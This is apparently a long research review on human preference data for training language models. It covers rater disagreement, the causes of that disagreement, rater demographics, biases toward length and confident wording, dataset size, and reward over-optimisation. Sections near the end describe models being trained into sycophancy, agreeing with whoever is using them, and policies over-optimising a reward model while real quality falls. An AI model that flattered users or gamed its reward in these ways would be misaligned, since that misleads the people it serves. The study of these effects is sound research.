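Raters don't obviously agree more now that models are better. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected judgements on 5,651 pairs of long AI-written research reports from at least three experts per pair, all with master's degrees or higher. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, for a kappa of 0.43, and all the experts judging a pair agreed on 57.8% of the pairs. Kappa was higher for reports on law (0.50) than on the arts (0.35).

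The 71.4% rate is close to the 2020 rate for Reddit summaries, but the task was very different, and the researchers deliberately made it hard by removing reports with obvious factual errors or disorganised citations and keeping the two best for each question. As models improve, ordinary comparisons may also have no bad answer to reject.

In another recent study, much of the disagreement was about whether to call a tie. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) had six people compare 120 pairs of answers. The researchers excluded one person who agreed with the others less than they agreed among themselves. Excluding that person raises the measured agreement, whether they were careless or just had unusual taste. The remaining five had a moderate overall agreement of 0.47 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works for any number of raters. In 63% of their disagreements,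 one person called a tie and the other picked a winner. When two raters both picked a winner, their average kappa was 0.68.

Agreement was lower in *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), in which 468 crowdworkers scored 900 chatbot responses for how well they supported the user's control over decisions. The alpha between one person's scores and the average of the others' was 0.32, compared with 0.58 between the scores of OpenAI's o3 model and the human average. The researchers tended to side with o3 when they reviewed cases where it and the crowdworkers differed, and they suspected that the workers had lacked knowledge or time.

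### Contested pairs in MultiPref and HelpSteer2

An average agreement rate doesn't show which comparisons people disagree about. Zhang and colleagues studied this using the individual judgements in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, where most of the prompts came from real users.

MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs. Four raters judged each pair and could call a tie or say that one response was slightly or significantly better. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, including those its creators had removed because raters disagreed too much. Its raters scored each response separately, so Zhang and colleagues counted a one-point difference between two responses as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one.

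One study counted a pair as diverging if raters chose opposite responses, unless every rater had called a tie or had only a slight preference. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs diverged, compared with 24% in HelpSteer2. The study measured agreement with a version of kappa that penalises opposite strong preferences far more than a difference between "slightly" and "significantly" better, and found 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. Raters in the two datasets used different formats, so HelpSteer2's higher kappa doesn't establish that its raters were better.

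These shares are high enough to matter, but they don't by themselves show that people want different things. The more people judge a pair, the more likely at least one is to dissent. If every comparison had a right answer and each rater missed it 17% of the time, four raters would disagree on 52% of pairs. Some of those disagreements would be too slight to count, but random error could still produce a figure like 39%.

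In 74 of the 500 MultiPref pairs that Zhang and colleagues set aside for testing, some raters significantly preferred one response and others significantly preferred the other.

MultiPref assumed no variation among its crowdworkers or among its experts, but Jha found that the two experts gave different answers on 50.1% of pairs. Jha also found that the two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of the 2,885 pairs where the experts agreed with each other and the crowdworkers did too.

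That 9.2% is weak evidence of a difference in standards between experts and crowdworkers. If all four people shared the same standards and erred 17% of the time, about 8% of such pairs would still end in a two-against-two reversal. The figure mainly shows that when two people agree, the next two can easily contradict them.

Rankings of whole models were steadier. Six models ranked in the same order whether Jha used the experts' labels or the crowdworkers'. Jha warns against relying on this, because the result depended on how far apart the models were. With the same amount of variation, a ranking of ten models would have an 86% chance of at least one change. A reward model is also less protected from this variation than a ranking is, because it learns from each label separately.

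### Ten causes of disagreement

Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and sorted the apparent causes into ten categories. A pair can have several causes, so the percentages add up to about 160.

| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear request | Asked to pretend to be a database server, one response describes itself as a server and the other shows a command prompt | 20% | 22% |
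| Length | Asked whether a gold or silver necklace is the better gift, one response takes 356 words and the other 53 | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Two styles of hot pot compared in a numbered list or under headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Two recipes for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | Two explanations of Schrödinger's cat, one more technical than the other | 10% | 10% |
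| Safety | Asked about acceptable ways to discipline a pet physically, one response objects and the other offers some | 16% | 0% |
| Capability | Given a sum in garbled spelling, one response says it can't be evaluated and the other tries | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | Asked for ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government, one response refuses and the other helps | 5% | 4% |
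| Two kinds of refusal | Two ways of challenging a prejudiced question about Latinos | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | Asked for an algorithm in number theory, the responses name different ones | 14% | 24% |

Length is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. Earlier research found that raters favour longer responses on average, but in these pairs some people favoured the longer response and others the shorter.

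Safety and refusals account for many disagreements in MultiPref and almost none in HelpSteer2. MultiPref includes prompts from an Anthropic dataset designed to provoke harmful answers, so the difference probably comes from the prompts.

To check the categories, three of the researchers independently labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset. Their kappas were 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2 when only identical sets of causes counted as agreement. With partial credit for overlapping sets, agreement was 0.68 and 0.62. This is reasonable for a task with so many possible answers, but it means the percentages are approximate.

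Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preference rather than mistakes, but the evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. The researchers inferred the causes from the responses and did not ask the raters for their reasons. No category covers a rater who misclicked or stopped paying attention. If that happened on the necklace question, length would still look like the cause, because one answer is almost seven times as long as the other. Many uncontested pairs must also differ in length or format. Categorizing a sample of those pairs in the same way would have shown whether such differences are more common where raters disagree.

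The last category covers errors in the AI's response. One rater may notice an error that another misses, so these pairs may well have a right answer even though the raters disagree.

### Reward models on contested pairs

A reward model that reflected disagreement among raters would give similar rewards to the two responses in a contested pair. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry reward models on each dataset, starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and tested whether they did this. The table shows the average probability that each model assigned to the response it scored higher, where 0.5 means no preference. "Majority" models were trained on one aggregated label per pair, and "all" models were trained on every rater's label.

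| Test pairs | MultiPref, majority | MultiPref, all | HelpSteer2, majority | HelpSteer2, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody opposed the majority's choice | 0.786 | 0.669 | 0.751 | 0.718 |
| Most raters called a tie | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.673 | 0.631 |
| Diverging preferences | 0.798 | 0.663 | 0.722 | 0.678 |
| Diverging, with strong preferences on both sides | 0.820 | 0.690 | 0.731 | 0.694 |

On MultiPref, the majority model was as confident about contested pairs (0.798) as about agreed ones (0.786). Those probabilities correspond to reward gaps of roughly 1.4 and 1.3. The model was most confident about the pairs that divided people most. On HelpSteer2, it was slightly less confident about contested pairs (0.722) than about agreed ones (0.751), so the same problem exists there but is milder.

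The models could detect ties to some extent, but they couldn't distinguish clear differences that everyone valued in the same way from those that people valued in opposite ways. This makes sense for length. If most raters prefer detail, the model learns to reward it and gives a much higher score to a very long answer than to a shorter one, even though a minority strongly dislikes long answers.

Training on every label lowered the model's confidence overall. On MultiPref, its average confidence fell from 0.762 to 0.647, almost exactly its accuracy in predicting individual raters' choices (0.648). But confidence fell by similar amounts whether raters agreed or disagreed on a pair. When Zhang and colleagues used small reward gaps to identify contested pairs, both versions of the model did slightly worse than chance. Reward models designed to predict disagreement did better.

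During reinforcement learning, the policy would therefore get about as much reward for taking one side of a contested question as for answering an uncontested one correctly. AI judges can also fail to treat contested comparisons differently from agreed ones. A language model that Zhang and colleagues used as a judge picked a winner in 73.8% of MultiPref's contested pairs and 73.1% of its agreed ones.

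### The same person, asked twice

Few studies of human ratings have asked the same person the same question twice.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) is a study of automatically written reward formulas for robots in which two of the researchers acted as the raters. They watched clips of simulated robots and used five-point scales to score how far the robot had completed its task and how natural it looked. Some clips appeared again without warning.

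| Question | Same rater, same score twice | Two raters, same score |
|---|---|---|
| Did the robot complete the task? | 84% of 19 pairs | 42% of 24 pairs |
| Did it move naturally? | 62% of 16 pairs | 53% of 17 pairs |

On completion, each rater scored consistently, but the two often gave different scores. They ranked the clips similarly (correlation 0.83), so most of the difference probably came from how strictly each scored. On naturalness, raters matched their own earlier scores only slightly more often than they matched each other's. Agreement between raters alone might therefore have suggested that completion was the less settled question.

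These samples are too small to be strong evidence, since one or two clips would change each percentage by several points. The raters also knew the purpose of the study and may have remembered some clips. And scoring robot videos is very different from choosing between chatbot answers.

For chatbot answers, the closest evidence comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, which had people repeat comparisons of responses from GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5. They made the same choice 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when they had first said "much better" and 58.6% when they had first said "slightly better". These groups had 46 and 29 comparisons, so the difference could be chance, but it fits the assumption developers make when they discard weak preferences, which is that those preferences are less reliable. The researchers then tested their reward model only on strong preferences.

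The low figure is surprising because participants were judging answers to their own questions, using facts about their own lives, so they didn't have to guess what another user wanted. If people depart at random from their usual preference, 68% self-agreement means they do so in about 20% of their choices. The true rate may be lower, because a change from a preference to a tie also counted as a mismatch.

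A person's choice can also depend on whether they score two responses separately or compare them directly. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 computer science students judge 720 pairs from Anthropic's dataset. Each student judged the same pairs both ways, at different times. Two students comparing the same pair directly gave the same answer (first response, second response or no preference) 59% of the time. A student's direct comparison matched the preference implied by their own scores 60% of the time.

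Students therefore changed their own answers between formats about as often as they disagreed with one another. The pairs that caused sharp disagreement also mostly differed between the two formats. This suggests that a dataset does not contain a fixed set of controversial comparisons that a developer could find once and set aside.

*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) proposes checking raters' effort with hidden repeats. It finds that repeats can be more informative than comparing raters with experts, especially when opinion is almost evenly divided, because a careful rater may then disagree with the expert for good reasons. The method assumes that careful people mostly repeat their choices. If people judging answers to their own questions typically repeat 68% of their choices, a company that dismissed everyone who repeated fewer than 80% would lose many of its careful raters.

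### Error, taste or no settled preference

The best evidence that disagreement is error comes from Stiennon and colleagues, whose researchers agreed about 95% of the time after discussing comparisons. Raters can check a summary against the original post, and someone who missed an invented detail will usually change their mind when a colleague points it out. HumanAgencyBench's crowdworkers may also have missed things a better-informed person would have noticed.

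But discussion can produce agreement in other ways. These researchers had written the definition of a good summary together, and people who work together may defer to whoever argues most confidently. Their agreement would be more convincing if strangers reached the same verdicts after separate discussions. Stiennon and colleagues also found that leaving out the raters who agreed least didn't improve their reward model, which is hard to explain if those raters were mainly adding mistakes to the data.

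The case that disagreement reflects taste is stronger for open-ended chat, where no fact settles whether a gift recommendation should take 53 words or 356. Jha provides another reason. If people disagreed mainly because the better response was hard to spot, they should disagree less often when one response comes from a much stronger model. In MultiPref, however, the expert and crowdworker majorities differed on 48.1% of pairs between closely matched models and 51.4% of pairs between the most unequal ones. This isn't decisive, because a stronger model doesn't always write the better response, but disagreement should have fallen at least somewhat if difficulty were the main cause.

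*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that raters sometimes have no settled preference, so some ratings reflect neither error nor taste. The paper draws on decades of survey research in which people answered political questions and gave nearly unrelated answers when asked again months later. In PRISM, a dataset of conversations scored by the participants, one person gave identical exchanges, "Hello" followed by an offer of help, scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

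The researchers found 44 cases in which the same person's scores for identical content differed by at least 15 points. They judged that 25 showed no real preference and that 14 showed a preference made up on the spot. For example, one person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 points and later at 54, perhaps seeing it first as balanced and then as evasive. Only one case looked to them like a genuine but unsettled view. These proportions apply only to inconsistent ratings. The researchers also assigned the categories largely from the content, so a careless click on a greeting would look the same as having no preference.

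They also report that inconsistent ratings can shift the average instead of cancelling out. In a second dataset, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were, and the less consistent half gave scores about 13 points lower out of 100. Removing the most inconsistent people changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Some of this may come from the scale itself, since a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 will look consistent whatever their reasons.

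Raters may also disagree because they interpret the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Each rater could give the same answer when asked again, so hidden repeats wouldn't reveal the problem. The barking-dog prompt could divide raters this way even if they would all want the same answer for themselves. In that case, clearer instructions might help more than extra labels.

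Each explanation probably holds for some comparisons. Neither MultiPref nor HelpSteer2 can show how many, because neither has the same person judging a pair twice.

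## Who the raters are, and the errors most raters share

The people who rated responses for the early language-model projects came from a few countries. Stiennon and colleagues sent their summary raters an optional, anonymous survey and got 21 replies. Of the respondents, 45% were American, 30% were Filipino, and the rest were South African, Serbian, British, Turkish or Indian. Two-thirds were under 40, nobody was 60 or older, and about 85% had a university degree.

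Ouyang and colleagues surveyed the InstructGPT contractors and got 19 replies. Of those who replied, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and three-quarters were under 35. Both projects recruited through Upwork and Scale, but the American share was 17% for InstructGPT and 45% for the other. One reply more or less would change these figures by about five points. The InstructGPT researchers wanted a team sensitive to the preferences of different groups, but for legal reasons they couldn't hire by demographic criteria, so they asked applicants which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech for.

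### Tests on raters who supplied no training data

A narrow pool of raters is a problem only if people outside it would choose differently. To check whether InstructGPT had learned only its training raters' preferences, Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group from the same suppliers and used none of its judgements in training. The second group preferred InstructGPT to its predecessor, GPT-3, about as often as the training raters did.

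The researchers also divided the training raters into five groups. They trained a reward model on four groups' comparisons, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this with each group left out in turn. The reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of choices by raters in the groups they were trained on and 69.6% of choices by raters in the group left out, with margins of error below one percentage point.

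A gap of about 3 points is small, so the reward models had mostly learned preferences that the groups had in common. But if the groups were equal in size, each model had learned from about 32 people, and many individual quirks would have averaged out. A model trained on one contractor's preferences and tested on those of the other 39 might have done much worse. The experiment therefore supports using a team of 40, but it isn't evidence that a single rater would be enough.

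The second group's choices are also weak evidence about the public. The group came from the same suppliers, so its members probably also took paid online work in English. They chose between InstructGPT and a model that often failed to attempt the task, and the training raters had picked InstructGPT 85% of the time. Two people who disagree about the best advice on a barking dog may still both prefer either answer to one that ignores the question. If the second group worked from the same instructions, it would also have rewarded the hedging that those instructions seem to have encouraged in the first group.

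Ouyang and colleagues call the test preliminary and point out that the raters were only one of several narrow groups involved. The customers who supplied most of the prompts, for example, came mainly from a waiting list that had started with OpenAI employees, which biased it towards the company's networks.

### Larger panels

Several teams have since recruited much larger and more varied groups. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024) covers conversations that people from around the world had with chatbots, often about contentious subjects. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) describes a survey in five countries and Community Alignment, a preference dataset that the team at Meta then collected. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, a panel large enough to compare many demographic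 groups. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon et al., 2026) describes OpenAI's attempt to record the reasons behind people's preferences.

| Panel | People | Where | What each person did |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 | Born in 75 countries | Held about six conversations and scored up to four opening responses in each |
| Meta's survey | 15,000 | United States, France, Italy, Brazil, India | Picked one of four responses to each of 20 prompts |
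| Community Alignment | 3,603 | The same five countries | Picked one of four responses at each turn, in 26 conversations at the median |
| HUMAINE | 23,404 | United States and Britain | Talked to two models at once and picked the better one |
| CoVal | About 1,000 | 19 countries | Ranked four responses to each of up to 20 prompts and rated criteria for a good answer |

These panels are broader than a team of contractors, but they don't represent humanity as a whole. PRISM and HUMAINE recruited through Prolific, a website where people do paid research tasks, and PRISM and CoVal included only people who could read English.

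In PRISM, the rankings of the 21 chatbots depended on who rated them. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 was four places lower among participants in the United States, a small Llama model was seven places lower in Asia, and a small Mistral model was seven places higher in Africa. These shifts don't all reflect regional taste, because people in different places brought up different subjects and the ranking also depended on the subject. Chance played a part too, since which of the top ten models came first varied between random samples of 100 participants.

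Some differences in preference remained even when people asked much the same question. Kirk and colleagues found this among 14 participants, half of them religious, who had all asked more or less whether God exists.

The same team simulated letting a small group choose a chatbot for everyone. They drew 10, 20, 50 or 100 people at random from their American sample, picked the model those people had rated highest on average, and calculated how well it would suit the whole sample. Smaller groups were more likely to pick a worse model. The group's makeup also mattered. A hundred men tended to make a worse choice for the population than a hundred people of both sexes. A hundred white participants chose at least as well for the population as a mixed hundred, but their choices suited non-white participants less well, a difference that didn't show in the overall average.

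No model was the first choice of most American participants. Even the most popular one was the favourite of only 45% of them when shown alongside three other models picked at random.

### Variation within countries and between them

Meta's survey used hand-picked responses that expressed different values. Most of the prompts tested one of two contrasts from research on the World Values Survey, either traditional versus secular values or an emphasis on security versus self-expression. The prompts were everyday requests, such as help with a wedding toast or public speaking. People's preferences varied widely within each country, but the five countries looked similar overall. Zhang, Milli and colleagues suggest that the countries might have differed more on political questions.

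The variation within countries is probably smaller than it looks. Each person answered about seven prompts on each of these two contrasts, and the main analysis left out every case in which someone picked a fourth response, a Llama model's default. Americans picked it 61% of the time, which leaves the average American with fewer than three choices on each contrast. With so few choices, someone who picked at random could easily look strongly traditional or strongly secular. The country averages are much more reliable, since each comes from about 3,000 people.

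Leaving out the default response also removes a difference between countries. Its share ranged from 61% in the United States to 35% in India, with Italy, France and Brazil in between. This difference may reflect taste, but participants outside the United States mostly read translations, which could also have affected how the default response compared with the others.

For dataset builders, the most useful finding is that the responses shown to raters often leave out what some people would prefer. When Zhang, Milli and colleagues sampled four responses from one model in the usual way, 60% to 80% of the sets contained no response on the traditional side, or none on the security side. Some people who tell a model they are struggling with a loss would want an answer that draws on their faith, but if all four responses are secular, even a perfectly representative panel can't express that preference.

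To test how much this matters, the researchers had an AI judge pick responses according to each set of values, then trained models on its choices. With ordinary samples, including PRISM's original responses from 21 models, fine-tuning barely moved the models towards the chosen values. When the researchers asked one model for four responses with diverse values, the trained models beat the originals about 70% to 90% of the time. The AI judge both labelled the data and scored the results, so these figures measure whether training could pick up a preference, not whether people liked the results. Community Alignment uses the more varied sampling. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 of its prompts, so researchers can see how opinion divides on a single prompt.

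### Age, politics and ethnicity in HUMAINE

HUMAINE has enough people to compare 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity, politics and country. It ranked 28 models, and Petrova and colleagues measured how far a model's rank within one group differed from its overall rank. The average difference was 2.8 places for age groups, 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral model ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older group.

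Rank shifts can exaggerate differences in taste. Many of the lower-ranked models were too close together for the data to separate, so a slight change in preference could move one several places. The researchers also work for Prolific, which sells access to panels like this one, so they have a commercial interest in showing that the choice of panel matters.

A more basic gap is that the statistical model included effects for age, ethnicity and politics but none for the individual, even though some people took part several times. It can therefore show that age mattered more than politics, but not whether either mattered much compared with ordinary differences between two people of the same age and politics.

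CoVal gives a hint that individual differences are large. Participants wrote criteria for good answers to value-laden questions, and some criteria for the same prompt contradicted each other. Asked about universal basic income, for example, one person might want arguments on both sides and another a clear verdict. The researchers turned the criteria into a score and tested it on 982 people, some new and some returning. When two responses differed in score, a given person preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. The score matched the group's average ordering on about 75% of pairs. An average is easier to predict because much of what is particular to each person cancels out. (Random mistakes cancel out too, so the difference isn't all taste.)

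### Knowing the group or knowing the person

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) provide the clearest evidence against relying on demographics. They combined five datasets in which 2,614 people rated texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness or sentiment, or chatbot conversations for safety. They trained Llama 3 8B, with the same kind of output layer as a reward model, to predict each person's ratings. One version received only the text. Others also received the rater's demographics (age, gender, race and education), a unique ID number, or both.

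For raters who appeared in the training data, demographics improved the predictions somewhat, but the ID number improved them much more. Adding demographics to the ID number made almost no further difference. For raters the model had never seen, demographics hardly helped. The researchers found that demographics had mainly improved predictions for raters with a unique combination of attributes. If a dataset has only one Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, that description identifies her as an ID number would.

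This suggests that a rater's habits are mostly personal. The evidence isn't conclusive for preference data, because these people were rating texts, not choosing between responses, and the four broad attributes leave out much of a person's background, including politics. But other research has similar findings. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of work on disagreement between raters, concludes that individuals have stable preferences while the effects of identity depend on the task. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) cites an analysis of eight datasets in which attributes such as age, income and politics explained only a limited part of the variation between raters. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 people chose between possible actions in various scenarios, and the tendency to favour actions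 showing a given trait was similar across demographic groups.

A rater's identity can matter a good deal when the text is about identity. In *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025), a study of which tweets people call sexist, the odds of applying the label were 5.5 times as high for Black raters as for white raters. Yet differences between tweets accounted for 92% of the variation in labels. Both can be true if most tweets are clear cases and the rater's background matters mainly for the borderline ones.

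Groups may also share a preference but differ in its strength. *Exploring Human Perceptions of AI Responses* (2025) compared chatbot responses with versions revised to reduce risks. The odds of choosing the revised version were about half as high for native speakers of South Asian languages as for native English speakers, but the general preference for revised versions held across the groups.

None of this contradicts HUMAINE. Suppose that some raters choose the longer answer 80% of the time and others 20% of the time. If the first kind is slightly more common among older people, they might choose the longer answer 55% of the time and younger people 45%. A survey of thousands would easily detect that difference. But guesses about a rater's choices based on age alone would be right only 55% of the time, while guesses based on the rater's habits would be right 80% of the time.

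### Confident wording and missed errors

Nearly everyone makes some of the same errors, so comparing raters with each other won't reveal them. Researchers look for these errors by changing one feature of a response or by comparing people's judgements with an outside standard.

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) generated responses that varied in assertiveness and complexity. Assertiveness distorted people's judgements of which errors a response contained, and people preferred the more assertive responses. Overall preference scores reflected many kinds of error but gave too little weight to false statements and inconsistency. The researchers also found preliminary evidence that training on preference scores makes a model disproportionately more assertive.

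A majority vote corrects errors that only a minority of raters make, but if confident wording hides an error from most raters, voting can make things worse. Suppose each of three independent raters misses a false claim 30% of the time when the wording is tentative and 60% of the time when it is confident. The majority then misses the tentative claim 22% of the time and the confident one 65% of the time.

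People overlook factual errors even though they think facts are important. Before PRISM's participants talked to any chatbot, they rated the importance of qualities such as factuality, fluency and helpfulness at between 86 and 89 out of 100 on average. But these ratings were only weakly related to the reasons they later gave for picking a particular response. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the task's design might explain some of this.

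HUMAINE's participants called a tie on "trust, ethics and safety" 65% of the time, but on the overall winner only 10% of the time. In many conversations, then, people picked a winner without seeing any difference in how trustworthy the two models were. The models may have been equally trustworthy, or a short conversation about sport or cooking may have given people little chance to notice a difference.

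Instructions can push a shared bias in the other direction, as they seem to have done with InstructGPT's hedging. A developer who gives every rater the same instructions can offset their natural preference for confident answers, but can also replace it with a new error that every rater makes.

### Answers that agree with the rater

People also tend to like being agreed with. Petrova and colleagues cite a study by Li and colleagues (2024) that compared human and AI preferences. In it, people were less sensitive to errors and favoured responses that matched their own stance, while advanced language models put more weight on correctness.

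The effect of this tendency on a dataset depends on who does the rating. Contractors judging answers to other people's questions reward answers that match their own opinions, so the biases of conservative and progressive raters might partly cancel out in a politically balanced pool. When users rate answers to their own questions, each of them rewards agreement with the person asking. Their opinions differ, but their ratings all train the model to agree with whoever is using it. This may have contributed to GPT-4o's sycophancy in 2025, and a balanced sample of users wouldn't have prevented it.

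### Length

Raters disagree about how long an answer should be, but on average they often favour longer answers. Stiennon and colleagues tried to limit this effect by using only posts whose human-written summaries were 24 to 48 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). Their models still learned to write longer summaries.

People preferred the larger model's summaries to the human-written ones about 70% of the time, or about 65% after Stiennon and colleagues adjusted for length. Length also accounted for about a third of that model's advantage over a model of the same size trained only to imitate human summaries.

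PRISM found a similar pattern in conversation. Its developers told the chatbots to keep their answers to 50 words or fewer, partly so that length wouldn't influence the scores, but longer answers still scored higher. So did answers with numbered points and answers that ended in a question. Refusals scored lower, as did answers in which the chatbot said it was an AI without opinions. But together these features explained only 6% of the variation in scores.

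Neither result comes from an experiment that varied only length. Longer summaries can cover more of a post, and Stiennon and colleagues accept that a longer summary may be better if the reader wants coverage more than brevity. Preferring longer text is clearly an error only when the extra words add nothing the reader can use. Preferring a false claim because it is worded confidently is more clearly an error.

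### How the pool changes each kind of error

Hiring more raters affects these three sources of error differently. In the earlier example, raters choose longer answers either 80% or 20% of the time. Suppose the developer wants to know how often the public, half young and half older, prefers longer answers, and that everyone chooses them 10 percentage points more often than they would after careful reading. If each rater judges enough comparisons for random slips to cancel out, the typical errors in percentage points are as follows.

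| Raters | From individual habits | From leaving out older people | From the shared bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 young person | 30 | 5 | 10 |
| 100 young people | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| 1,000 young people | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| 1,000 people, half of them older | 1 | 0 | 10 |

The figures are invented, but the pattern follows from how averages work. The first two columns also fit what Kirk and colleagues found when they let small groups choose a chatbot. Larger random groups made better choices, and a group of 100 men made worse choices than a mixed group of 100.

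With a single rater, individual habits matter most, so choosing someone of a typical age or background does little good. In this example, the missing age group becomes a bigger problem than individual habits only when the developer has more than about 35 raters. Recruiting different people starts to help more than recruiting additional similar ones at roughly the size of InstructGPT's team.

Hiring more raters doesn't correct an error that nearly everyone makes. The developer may not know the error exists, because raters who share a bias agree with each other just as they would if they were right. The developer also can't tell from one pool's ratings whether a shared taste is common to people in general or only to the group recruited, in which case wider recruitment would remove it. Factual errors can be tested for more directly, by checking the claims in the preferred responses against a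 reliable source. One careful person can do this and find mistakes that a large panel has approved.

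## Experiments on dataset size, label noise and labels per comparison

One careful person can also supply all the training data if the task is narrow enough. Christiano and colleagues taught the backflip with about 900 comparisons, apparently from one evaluator. They used about 800 to teach a simulated robot to move forward on one leg, and about 1,300 to teach the player in a driving game to stay level with other cars, although changes in the background disrupted its driving.

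Far fewer comparisons may not be enough even for a backflip. *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback* (2019) used the same method as a baseline, with 350 human judgements. The aim was to do as many backflips as possible in eight seconds, and the robot did one. This is only weak evidence of a minimum number of comparisons, because the paper presented a rival method and its version of the baseline may have differed in other ways.

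### Human labels against perfect ones

In their other experiments, Christiano and colleagues chose tasks with a known score, which they hid from the system being trained. A program with access to the score answered some sets of comparisons perfectly, and people answered others. People gave 700 answers for each robotics task and 5,500 for each Atari game.

| Task | Human labels compared with perfect ones | The researchers' explanation |
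|---|---|---|
| Most of the eight robotics tasks | Between half as efficient and equally efficient | – |
| Ant, a four-legged robot | Clearly better | Instructions told people to prefer a robot that was standing upright, which turned out to be a useful hint |
| Most of the seven Atari games | Similar or slightly worse, often matching 40% fewer perfect labels | Mistakes, inconsistency between contractors working on the same run, and an uneven pace of work |
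| Qbert | Failed to finish the first level | Short clips of this game can be confusing |
| Enduro, the driving game | Better | People rewarded any progress towards passing a car, which the system rarely managed by chance |

The robotics results for human labels come from one run per task, while those for perfect labels are averages of five runs, so small differences mean little. Two of the explanations are still relevant to the choice between one rater and several. One is that when raters are all supposed to judge the same thing, inconsistency between them is noise, which a single rater avoids. The other is that on Ant and Enduro, training on human labels worked better than training on the official score because people rewarded steps towards the goal as well as the goal itself.

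The backflip suited a single rater. Whoever gave the feedback also decided what counted as a good backflip, so the labels couldn't misrepresent anyone else's taste. A clip of one or two seconds showed nearly everything that mattered, and anyone could check the result by watching whether the robot landed upright. Advice about a barking dog has none of these advantages. The rater is usually judging it on someone else's behalf, and much of its quality depends on what happens after the chat ends.

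The timing of the comparisons also mattered. In a test with program-generated labels, the researchers gathered every comparison at the start of training instead of throughout. On the game Pong, this sometimes produced a player that avoided losing points but never tried to score, which led to very long rallies. The early comparisons covered only the kind of play the system could produce then. A small dataset is more likely to have gaps like this, whoever labels it.

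### Accuracy grows slowly with more data

Language models need more comparisons, and each additional comparison helps less. Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models of seven sizes on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries. Each doubling of the data raised accuracy on new comparisons by about 1.1 percentage points, while each doubling of the model's size raised it by about 1.8. The three doublings from 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons therefore added a little over three points. If the trend continued, another five points would take about 1.5 million comparisons.

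With a fixed number of judgements, collecting three per comparison would have left a third as many comparisons, which this slope suggests would lower accuracy by about 1.7 points. The cleaner labels would have to raise accuracy by more than that to be worthwhile. They might, since the majority vote of three raters matched the researchers noticeably more often than a single rater did, but the team didn't train a model on such labels to find out.

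The gain from doubling the data varies between datasets. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) compares four public datasets: Anthropic's helpful and harmless conversations, votes from Chatbot Arena, the safety dataset SafeRLHF, and UltraFeedback, which was rated by an AI model. Doubling the data helped most on SafeRLHF, where the average gain was between 2.4% and 4.7% depending on the reward model. Larger reward models gained less from each doubling than smaller ones.

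Those gains are for new comparisons from the same dataset. On RewardBench, more data often didn't help and sometimes hurt. In one case, 10,000 examples from SafeRLHF did better than 140,000 from Anthropic's dataset. Shen and colleagues conclude that a small dataset relevant to the task can beat a large one that isn't.

They also tested training on pairs of responses that differ more from each other. This often helped the smallest reward model, which had 350 million parameters, but made little difference for models with a billion parameters or more.

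### When training goes too far

A reward model's test-set accuracy is only part of what matters, because training pushes the policy towards responses that the reward model scores highly. If this goes too far, the predicted reward keeps rising while the quality it was supposed to measure falls, which is called over-optimisation.

Stiennon and colleagues trained several policies against an early version of their reward model, varying the penalty for drifting from the starting model, and asked raters to compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones. Light training improved the summaries, but heavier training made them worse, even though the reward model predicted further improvement. With the heaviest training, the reward model's predictions became negatively correlated with the raters' preferences.

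Measuring the effect in detail takes more human judgements than most teams can pay for. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore used a large reward model from the InstructGPT project in place of human raters. They treated this "gold" model's scores as the truth, used them to label up to 100,000 comparisons, and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels. They could then optimise against a proxy and check the gold score as often as they liked.

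They measured how far a policy had moved from its starting point by the KL divergence, which is the average of the logarithm used in the drift penalty. With *d* as the square root of that divergence, two formulas fitted the gold score *R*. One is for reinforcement learning and the other for best-of-*n* sampling, in which the model writes *n* responses and the reward model picks one:

best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(α − β*d*)

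reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(α − β log *d*)

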